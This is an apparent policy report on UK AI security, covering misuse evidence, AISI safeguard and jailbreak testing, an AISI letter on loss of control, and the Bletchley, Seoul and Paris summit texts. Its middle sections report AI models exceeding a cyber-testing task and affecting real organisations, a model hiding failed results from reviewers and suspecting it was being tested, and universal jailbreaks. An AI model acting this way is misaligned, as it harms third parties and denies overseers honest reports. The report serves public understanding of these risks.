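A randomised trial deals with this problem by using chance to decide who gets AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one with 153 novices in a real laboratory. It found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks with and without AI. This is the strongest published evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quickly turn an amateur into a capable biologist. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, so AI may still have helped somewhat.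 The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

The two sets of results are compatible, since AI clearly helps people with knowledge and planning, but the evidence that it helps novices with laboratory work is much weaker. AISI also found that models struggled to complete some biological design work from start to finish. When Kyle and McCallum warned about weapons in 2025, neither cited an attack involving AI. The public case for this warning therefore rests on capability tests and on how severe an attack would be.

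### Can safeguards stop misuse?

A dangerous capability matters less if the company that built the model can keep criminals from using it. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and often add a separate system that monitors conversations. AISI tests these safeguards by trying to get round them. In tests up to late 2025, it found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it examined.

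Some safeguards have improved greatly. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known method to get past the older system's safeguards, but over seven hours and a new method for the newer system's. A novice would presumably need far longer.

Biological misuse is one of the risks that companies guard against most heavily, and AISI found weaker protection in other areas. More capable models were not noticeably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, which suggests that safeguards depend mainly on how much effort a company puts into them. These tests are limited because a model that agrees to answer may still give an answer that is wrong or that a beginner couldn't use.

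Safeguards do little for open-weight models, because anyone can download the model and remove them, and the developer cannot recall it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became available in November 2026. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it roughly matched a model Anthropic had released in June. AISI used three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest.

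The UK can therefore expect a new hacking ability to become available to anyone who wants it roughly half a year after it appears in a closed model. British testers can measure an open-weight model but cannot withdraw it, so the UK has a practical reason to care about what developers in other countries, including China, agree to.

### What harm has already happened?

In late November 2026 a cyber attack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits and state pensions, The Straits Times reported. Burnham told the parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) was more cautious, saying that investigations were continuing and that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it.

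The disruption happened, but AI's role in it has so far only been inferred from how the attack looked. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since criminals have long used ordinary software to automate parts of an attack. Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, and its findings could settle whether AI played a role if the government publishes them.

Burnham's claim that November saw more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined would, if correct, be the most direct evidence that harm is rising. But The Straits Times reported the claim without any figures, and No 10 left it out of its account of the hearing. The comparison is hard to interpret without figures, since three attacks in November would be enough to make it true if there had been only two from May to October. A rise could also reflect investigators looking harder for signs of AI. The NCSC's latest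 annual count of serious incidents ends in August, so it can't be used to check the claim.

Better figures may come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations that provide essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the Cabinet Office also said the government would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI.

One of the best-documented incidents happened during AISI's own testing. In nine of 43 runs of a cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did then, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Nobody intended the harm, so the incident is more relevant to loss of control than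 to misuse, though it fell far short of people permanently losing control of a system.

### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

The severe loss of control that worries AISI has not happened, so warnings about it are forecasts. The fullest recent official statement is the four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to Burnham. Faisal (2026) quotes several of its main passages in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

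The directors' argument begins with the weakness of current safety techniques. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure that a model always behaves as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Both claims are consistent with the techniques working some of the time.

They also discussed AI's growing role in building new AI. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If this continues, AI could take over more and more of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, the letter said the prospect of this happening without human involvement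 had "come a lot closer in recent months".

De Zoete and Burnikell expected these trends to reinforce each other. Development could speed up and be done increasingly by AI systems, while people became less able to monitor those systems. Their main judgement was therefore that "on the current course" AI systems could gain abilities faster than people learn to supervise them, which might cause serious harm. The directors expressed their own doubt as "highly uncertain", a phrase that isn't on the probability yardstick and so has no corresponding percentage.

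Tests support parts of this argument. In the Trends Report, AISI found that models were getting much better at simplified versions of some tasks they would need to carry out to evade human control. It thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models trying without being prompted. In tests of Claude models in late 2025, AISI found no cases of them sabotaging safety research. That is fairly reassuring, but the models could reliably tell the safety tests from ordinary use when prompted, which makes good behaviour in a test less convincing.

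Results from 2026 are more worrying. The letter described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in records it was checking. Faisal reported that in most runs the model suspected it was being tested. These measurements of a model's behaviour support the letter's claim that oversight is difficult, but they cannot show how quickly AI will improve or whether better methods of control will arrive in time. The House of Lords Library noted that experts have identified only theoretical ways control might be lost.

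Burnham's warning of a "dangerous tipping point" was firmer than the directors' letter, which described what could happen if nothing changes. His call for a G20 agreement relies heavily on this forecast, although the evidence on cyber attacks is stronger. There is a reasonable argument for acting on a forecast, since by the time a severe loss of control is proven, people may no longer be able to correct it. But other governments will have to judge the risk largely from expert opinion and a small number of tests, many of which they cannot repeat. Burnham has offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries, which could help them check some of the evidence themselves.

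## How did the Bletchley and Seoul texts treat security and inclusion?

In the last week of October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the British government published several papers on the risks of frontier AI. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called this a "highly unusual step" and said that the papers included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He argued that companies should not be relied on to assess their own systems, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

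The paper closest to the agencies' own work was the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew on intelligence assessments as well as open research. The analysts expected AI to amplify existing dangers more than create new ones. They ranked digital risks such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025. They thought terrorists could use AI for propaganda, recruitment and planning, but the need for physical supplies would almost certainly still hold back sophisticated attacks. They excluded military uses of AI and did not discuss people losing control of it.

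*Frontier AI*, the government's main discussion paper, introduced loss of control into the government's case but was not a statement of policy. It called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and gave as much attention to harms to society, including false information, lost jobs and bias. It also pointed out that a model that discriminates is behaving in a way its developers did not intend, so bias can be seen as a small-scale case of the problem behind worries about loss of control.

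The summit's agenda was narrower than the discussion paper. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guide for the public, the organisers chose to concentrate on misuse and loss of control. They said they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. These processes included work at the Council of Europe, the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the G7.

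### Should China have been there?

Sunak invited China, against the wishes of some prominent members of his own party. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* quoted his foreign secretary, James Cleverly, as saying that the government could not keep the public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology.

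Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to the summit and work with allies. According to The Independent, she wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. Another former Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, said the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement".

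Inviting China to the Bletchley summit was awkward for the UK government. As Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted, the government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, kept the Chinese company Huawei out of the UK's 5G network, and joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software. The paper still cautiously favoured the invitation because China had both advanced AI and detailed rules for it. The government's foreign policy review had also left room for "constructive and predictable relations" with China.

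Truss's objection would be stronger against an agreement that relied on China's good faith, such as one in which the UK gave something up in return for a Chinese promise. The summit's declaration was non-binding, so the UK had little to lose if China ignored it, but China's signature is also weak evidence of how China will behave.

China's presence probably limited what the summit could discuss. The organisers' guide referred to combating misuse "by non-state actors", which left out hacking by governments and so made the security agenda one that China could support. Michael Frank noted this omission in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He wrote that many people in Washington who work on AI and cyber security see China as a major concern, but that it would have been incongruous to invite China and then argue with it about espionage.

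China attended the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the first day's discussions, lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as chair of the session on unpredictable advances in AI. A researcher at the University of Oxford later credited the UK with starting a broad forum instead of replicating the G7.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK had circulated a draft declaration dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, and some of the language was stronger than in the final version, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Both versions warned of catastrophic harm from AI models, but the final version changed their "most dangerous capabilities" to their "most significant capabilities". It also replaced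 a description of AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means roughly that a system might not do what people want.

The first two paragraphs of the final declaration cover benefits and rights. The governments affirm that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and connect it with human rights, public services and the UN's development goals. The third paragraph lists issues including human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy. The governments call all of these "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

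The Bletchley Declaration discusses frontier AI in its fourth paragraph. The governments say they are "especially concerned" about risks in cyber security and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They refer to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers both misuse and loss of control. They call it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better, a slightly stronger phrase than they use for bias and rights. The declaration does not use the words "national security".

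The difference between the two subjects is clearer in what the governments undertake to do. They set themselves an agenda on frontier AI with two parts:

- building a shared scientific understanding of the risks;
- developing policies in each country to deal with them, including better tests and more openness from AI companies.

The governments also resolve to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, to continue an inclusive global dialogue and to meet again in 2024. They set out no similar programme on bias or fairness, only a general resolution to work together on responsible AI. They "welcome" policies that could help poorer countries build their own AI capacity, but promise no money or specific help.

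Even the promises on frontier AI are loose. Each country may choose its own approach "based on national circumstances", and nobody has to license, delay or withdraw a model, so it would be hard to prove that any signatory had broken its promises.

That flexibility may have helped attract support. Twenty-eight countries backed the declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

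On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies went further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they backed testing new models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks" before and after release. The governments planned to share results where they could do so safely, and to work with others that had "aligned interests". The group did not include China, India, Brazil or any African country. The UK therefore obtained explicit language on national security at Bletchley, but in a separate text that it agreed mainly with close partners.

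### The objection that the agenda was too narrow

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit in an open letter to Sunak. They included trade union federations, human rights groups such as Amnesty International, and academics. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for Connected by Data, a campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the UK's AI Council, also signed.

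The signatories objected to the summit's subject and guest list. They thought the government was too interested in speculation about remote "existential risks", when AI was already harming people "in the here and now". Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their identity or postcode. They also wrote that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules.

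Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point about the agenda in a London speech on the summit's first day. She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

The organisers defended the agenda by saying that other forums were already dealing with these harms and that the summit should not duplicate their work. This argument had some merit, since the Council of Europe was negotiating its convention on AI and human rights at the time, although the UK later signed that convention and has still not ratified it.

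The organisers said that the summit had to be small, with around 100 participants, for the discussion to be useful. They held four official events beforehand, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of stakeholders. This consultation is a weaker defence of the guest list than the need for a small meeting, because consulting people beforehand does not give them a part in the summit itself. None of the four partners represented workers or people harmed by AI. Frank wrote that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited.

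The discussion at the summit was broader than the agenda suggested. On the first day, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a session on the effects of frontier AI on society. The session's summary describes these effects as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but noted that governments could address frontier risks and existing harms together. The UK and its partners also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa.

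The critics' complaint about who attended was stronger than their complaint about what the declaration left out, since the declaration covers nearly all the subjects they raised. Later events gave them more reason to worry about priorities. When Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, he promised it would study "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks. Sixteen months later, Kyle said the renamed institute would not focus on bias.

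### The Seoul texts

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". It calls for cooperation to protect democratic values and human rights, and to narrow the digital divides between and within countries. It also backs cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The text is general and lists no specific dangers. The European Union and the same ten countries that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley supported the declaration.

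The next day, ministers from a larger group agreed a more detailed text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that an AI model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The wording on oversight was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's reference to "issues of control", and it restored some of the concern that governments had removed from the October 2023 draft.

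The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would become severe if nobody took steps to reduce it. For example, governments and developers could agree in advance that a model able to guide a small group through the production of a nerve agent is too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. They would then not have to argue about it after tests showed that a new model had this ability, when the company might be days from a launch.

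The ministers in Seoul expressed an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit, in France, but did not set any thresholds. The British press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made this sound firmer, saying countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds.

The ministerial statement gave more specific warnings about weapons and control than the Bletchley Declaration, and it was also firmer on inclusion, which it covered in a separate section. The ministers recognised that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably". They committed to promoting AI education and helping to build people's skills, and they wanted more joint research with developing countries. At Bletchley, governments had mostly just welcomed such efforts. The ministers still named no sums of money or deadlines.

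Neither Seoul text uses the phrase "national security" or mentions cyber attacks, even though the NCSC had published its first assessment of AI and hacking four months earlier. The UK was evidently willing to accept a declaration that did not cover its best-documented security concern.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the ministerial statement. China attended the summit in person and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, but it did not sign. Britain gave no reason for this in its press release. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either, so the stronger language on severe risks may not be why China didn't.

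A Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, did sign a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It was one of 16 companies that agreed to them on the first day of the summit, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More companies later joined the commitments, which are voluntary. As the law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

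This is more concrete than anything the governments promised at either summit, because it includes a condition under which a company would have to stop. But each company decides for itself what risk is intolerable, and a company that sets a high threshold could keep its promise without changing its plans. The signatories of the 2023 open letter had complained that AI companies were shaping their own rules, and the Seoul commitments support their complaint on this point.

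The UK led the Bletchley summit and jointly led the Seoul summit, and the main texts of both combined warnings about severe risks with principles on rights, fairness and development. The UK accepted more detailed language on inclusion at Seoul than at Bletchley, so such language cannot by itself explain why the UK refused to sign the Paris statement less than nine months later.

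## Why did the UK refuse to sign the Paris statement?

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. It had more than 1,000 participants, far more than the Bletchley summit. In CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli wrote that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey "optimism and opportunity" instead of talking mainly about safety. Starmer chose not to attend, and Kyle represented the UK.

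Diplomats had almost finished the main text before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's national delegations had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February. Reports then emerged that American officials disliked some of the wording, including "sustainable and inclusive AI". According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, Kyle told Politico on 10 February that the UK "was in negotiations" and called the United States an "unignorable force". The next day France published the statement without the support of the UK or the United States.

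### What the statement contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs. In the third, the signatories affirmed six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation to thrive and avoiding market concentration;
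- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and sustainable growth;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- reinforcing international cooperation on governance.

The signatories attached a few practical steps to these priorities. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, launched a platform to support "public interest AI" through shared digital tools, training and finance. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

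In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" on many subjects, including safety, human rights, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both under the United Nations. The UN General Assembly had already set out these plans in the Global Digital Compact.

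The statement's paragraph on safety is only three sentences long. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which covers problems such as false information, and to continue work on transparency. They named no other danger in that paragraph. They did not mention cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control anywhere in the statement, although governments had raised all three at the earlier summits.

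The Paris statement does not mention thresholds for severe risks, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit. Its signatories also backed the UN's future scientific panel without mentioning the first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published a week earlier. That report originated at the Bletchley summit, so the omission may have annoyed the British, although no official said so.

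### What could "national security" have meant?

A note attached to the statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The UK's main objection is therefore unlikely to have been the lack of rules for armies or intelligence agencies, because that would have meant asking France to widen the civil scope that the UK itself had set when it started the summits.

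The UK could still have wanted the text to cover threats that come from civil technology. For example, if a criminal gang uses a commercial AI model to break into a hospital's network, the attack may be a national security matter even though the model is a civil product. Governments can discuss how to prevent such attacks without discussing weapons or spying. No 10 also referred to the challenge AI poses to national security, which fits such threats better than it fits the state's own use of AI.

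The statement excludes military uses of AI, but its paragraph on governance refers to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. A defence official might have objected to that reference, but the government has not mentioned it in any of its public explanations.

### How many countries signed?

News reports gave several totals for the signatories, partly because the French presidency published more than one list. Its first list in English had 73 entries, including Estonia twice, and mixed countries with international organisations, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face.

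The presidency also issued the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), which has a cleaner list. Its 60 entries are 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The list includes Cambodia, which was missing from the first one. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same names in English.

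The widely quoted figure of 60 countries therefore includes two regional bodies. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025) reported 57 countries plus the Vatican, which agrees with the French list. The total of 61 in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* doesn't match either list. The UK and the United States were the only G7 countries that did not sign.

### Vance's speech and No 10's explanations

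Vice-President JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February, during his first trip abroad in office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and criticised the EU's rules on online content and privacy. He also said that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

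Vance did talk about security, but the threat he described was China, though he did not name it. He told other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant letting those regimes into their "information infrastructure". China signed the statement. Its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away as Vance spoke, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025).

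Soon after the speech, it emerged that the UK and the United States had not signed. Downing Street at first refused to comment on "live" discussions. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025), published just before 2pm, reported that the prime minister's spokesman said only that the UK would sign initiatives that were in its "national interests". An early BBC report quoted Downing Street as saying it had been unable to agree "all parts" of the text, without identifying them. The decision may not have been final then. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that discussions were continuing and that the French presidency thought more countries could sign in the next few hours.

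By 5pm a No 10 spokesman had given a fuller answer, saying that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). He also gave the explanation that later became standard, that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" and lacked "practical clarity on global governance", though the government never defined "practical clarity".

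These answers are compatible but differ in emphasis. A government can cite the national interest for almost any decision. "Opportunity and security" suggests that the UK had economic objections as well as security ones, but the fuller answer doesn't mention the economy. Only the complaint about governance and national security is specific enough to check against the text of the Paris statement.

The minister responsible for the decision was vaguer, saying there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", according to MLex's *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. The next morning Alex Norris, the communities minister, denied on Sky News that the UK had sided with the new American administration. He said the government had decided based on "what's best for the British people", LBC reported.

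### What ministers told Parliament

On 12 February a member of the House of Lords asked what the government made of the declaration and whether it would suggest any amendments. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied two weeks later that the UK had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team and agreed with much of the text. He then repeated No 10's sentence about practical clarity and national security almost word for word, but did not answer the question about amendments. His reply appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

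The subject came up again on 29 April, during questions about AI legislation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the UK was going backwards, given that it had signed the Seoul text the year before. Vallance said it was not, and pointed to AISI's work. Baroness Kramer, also a Liberal Democrat, then asked why the UK had refused to sign and which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance said he was "very happy to write" to her with "the precise details", according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2025). It is unclear whether he sent the letter.

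Kramer's question is awkward for the government. If the UK refused only because the statement left things out, Vallance could have told her that there were no words to remove and named what was missing. Instead he implied that there were precise details to give. Downing Street's early remark about not agreeing "all parts" of the text also suggests that the UK disliked something in it.

Lord Effingham asked the government again on 7 July. Baroness Twycross, a minister in a different department who was responsible for gambling and heritage, replied on 24 July. She used the same sentence as before, adding that security remained "a vital part of AI's future" and that the UK looked forward to discussing it further (Twycross, 2025).

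Government departments often reuse agreed wording, so the repetition doesn't suggest that ministers were hiding something. Neither Vallance's written answer nor Twycross's letter identifies a disputed phrase or an amendment the UK had proposed, and five months after the summit Parliament knew little more about the objection than journalists had learned on the day.

### Did the UK sign anything in Paris?

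The refusal drew criticism from British organisations that work on AI policy. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), he also called for stronger action against AI-generated misinformation. The Paris signatories promised to keep addressing that risk, but so vaguely that a British signature would have changed little in practice. Dudfield's point about credibility is stronger, because the UK had asked others to endorse its own text at Bletchley.

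Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, criticised the government's explanation, telling the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. Later parliamentary answers did not clarify this.

The government replied that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cyber security. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article on a website about AI, reported that the UK and the United States signed none of three other statements at the summit: the leaders' statement, one on work and one on military AI.

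| Paris text | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Statement on AI and work | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Statement on military AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | Supported | Not among the supporting governments |
| Joint analysis of cyber risks to AI systems | Co-signed by the NCSC | No American agency among the co-signers |

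The coalition on sustainability brings together governments, companies and researchers to reduce AI's environmental impact. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (French Ministry of Ecological Transition, 2025) lists the UK as one of ten governments that supported it. *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, 2025) also lists the UK as a participant.

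*Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), the cyber security text, is a technical document that explains how to protect AI systems from attackers. An attacker might, for example, corrupt a model's training data or extract confidential information from the model. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, led the work, and agencies from 18 other countries co-signed the document. The agencies recommended that organisations keep people involved in critical decisions and track how their AI systems connect to other systems.

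The government's reply was therefore accurate, though "agreements" is too strong a word for a technical analysis and a statement of support. The cyber document did not fill the gap that the UK had complained about. The agencies acknowledged that AI already lowers the skill needed for some attacks, but they excluded attacks carried out with AI from its scope and did not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

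### Was the statement too weak on security?

The government's explanation fairly describes the text. The Paris statement covered severe risks in much less depth than the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and a government source told The Guardian that it "wasn't strong enough on security". People with no reason to defend the British government made similar complaints. *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (Carroll, 2025) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the signatories' only plan for safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless". CSIS noted that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

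In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas welcomed the move from talk of existential threats towards human rights, inclusivity and work. But this is a disagreement about what the statement should have covered, and it doesn't make the government's description of it wrong.

The statement's weakness does not clearly explain why the UK refused to sign it. The text was non-binding, so the UK could have signed it and publicly asked for more on security at the next summit. The UK had accepted a similarly general leaders' declaration in Seoul, though a more detailed ministerial text accompanied that one. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore all signed in Paris, although they had joined the UK at Bletchley in backing safety tests that covered national security. They either worried less about the omissions or thought the omissions did not justify refusing to sign.

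### Did the UK object to particular words?

Reports on the American objections focused on terms such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". Those words are unlikely to have been the problem for the UK. In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, countries welcomed efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation". The Seoul Declaration had "inclusive" in its title. On the day it rejected the Paris statement, the UK supported a coalition for sustainable AI.

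The references to the United Nations are a more plausible reason, since the UK said it was unhappy with the passage on governance. But the UK did not oppose UN involvement in general. In early 2025 the UK government's *FST letter on AI governance* listed the UN, G7 and G20 as forums where the UK was committed to international cooperation. The UK may have objected to how the statement described the UN's role, or to the lack of detail about how UN work would fit with the summits.

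One relevant change to the draft concerned the mapping of AI governance. A summit working group that included 29 states had spent seven months trying to map the fields that AI governance covers and what each one needs, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. In the draft of 7 February, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version they only took note of discussions in international forums.

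This was the main substantive change after 7 February, and it made the text vaguer on the subject where the UK wanted clarity. It is not known who asked for the change. The paragraph on trust and safety did not change. If Kyle's team asked for stronger language on national security in the last days of the negotiation, the French did not add any.

The statement also touched on sensitive British policies. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration and listed the protection of intellectual property as a subject for global reflection. The UK was then consulting on whether AI companies could train models on copyright works unless the owners opted out, as the Law Gazette explained. A British official might have preferred to leave intellectual property out, but listing it as a discussion topic would not have stopped the government from changing its copyright law.

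An objection to wording would explain why Downing Street talked about "parts" of the declaration and why Vallance promised Kramer precise details, but not why ministers didn't disclose those details. Diplomats sometimes avoid naming disputed phrases so as not to embarrass the host, but by July there was little reason left to do so.

### Was it about growth and investment?

Four weeks before the summit, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out how AI could increase growth and improve public services. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the plan as part of an effort to change the perception that it was harder than it should be to develop and invest in AI in the UK. BusinessCloud wrote that Labour had "ditched the cautious approach" of the previous government. A government trying to attract AI companies might not have wanted to sign a text that investors associated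 with European regulation.

This would explain why No 10 mentioned "opportunity" on the day. It also fits the reaction of UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, which cautiously welcomed the refusal. The BBC reported that UKAI's chief executive, Tim Flagg, asked how the industry could balance its environmental responsibilities with its growing need for energy.

But the statement posed very little threat to business. Its signatories did not promise to regulate anything, and one of their six priorities was to help innovation thrive, though some commentary, including Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, described it as a call for regulation. France signed while announcing more than €109 billion of investment in AI. Countries that compete with the UK for AI companies, including Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed too. Flagg's worry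 about energy is also an unlikely reason for the refusal, because the UK joined the sustainability coalition.

After the first day, ministers stopped mentioning opportunity when they explained the decision. The growth plan may have made the government less enthusiastic about the statement, but it doesn't convincingly explain why the government refused to sign.

### Did the UK follow Washington?

Many observers suspected that the US position influenced the UK's refusal. Tasioulas thought the refusal came partly from "a strategic alignment with the US". The two countries refused on the same day, soon after Vance's speech, and the UK had reason to avoid a quarrel. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that the UK would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with his administration.

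Downing Street denied any connection and said that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to accept at face value, since the press had already reported American objections and Kyle had answered questions about them the day before. Washington had not yet given an official reason, and the spokesperson may have meant this, but the denial was still weak.

There is also good evidence that the UK did not simply copy the United States. The UK complained that the text was too weak on security, while Vance thought governments were already too worried about safety. CSIS concluded that the two countries had refused for "very different reasons". The UK also supported the sustainability coalition without the United States, although Washington reportedly disliked the subject. If the UK had only wanted to please Trump, it could have stayed out of the coalition too.

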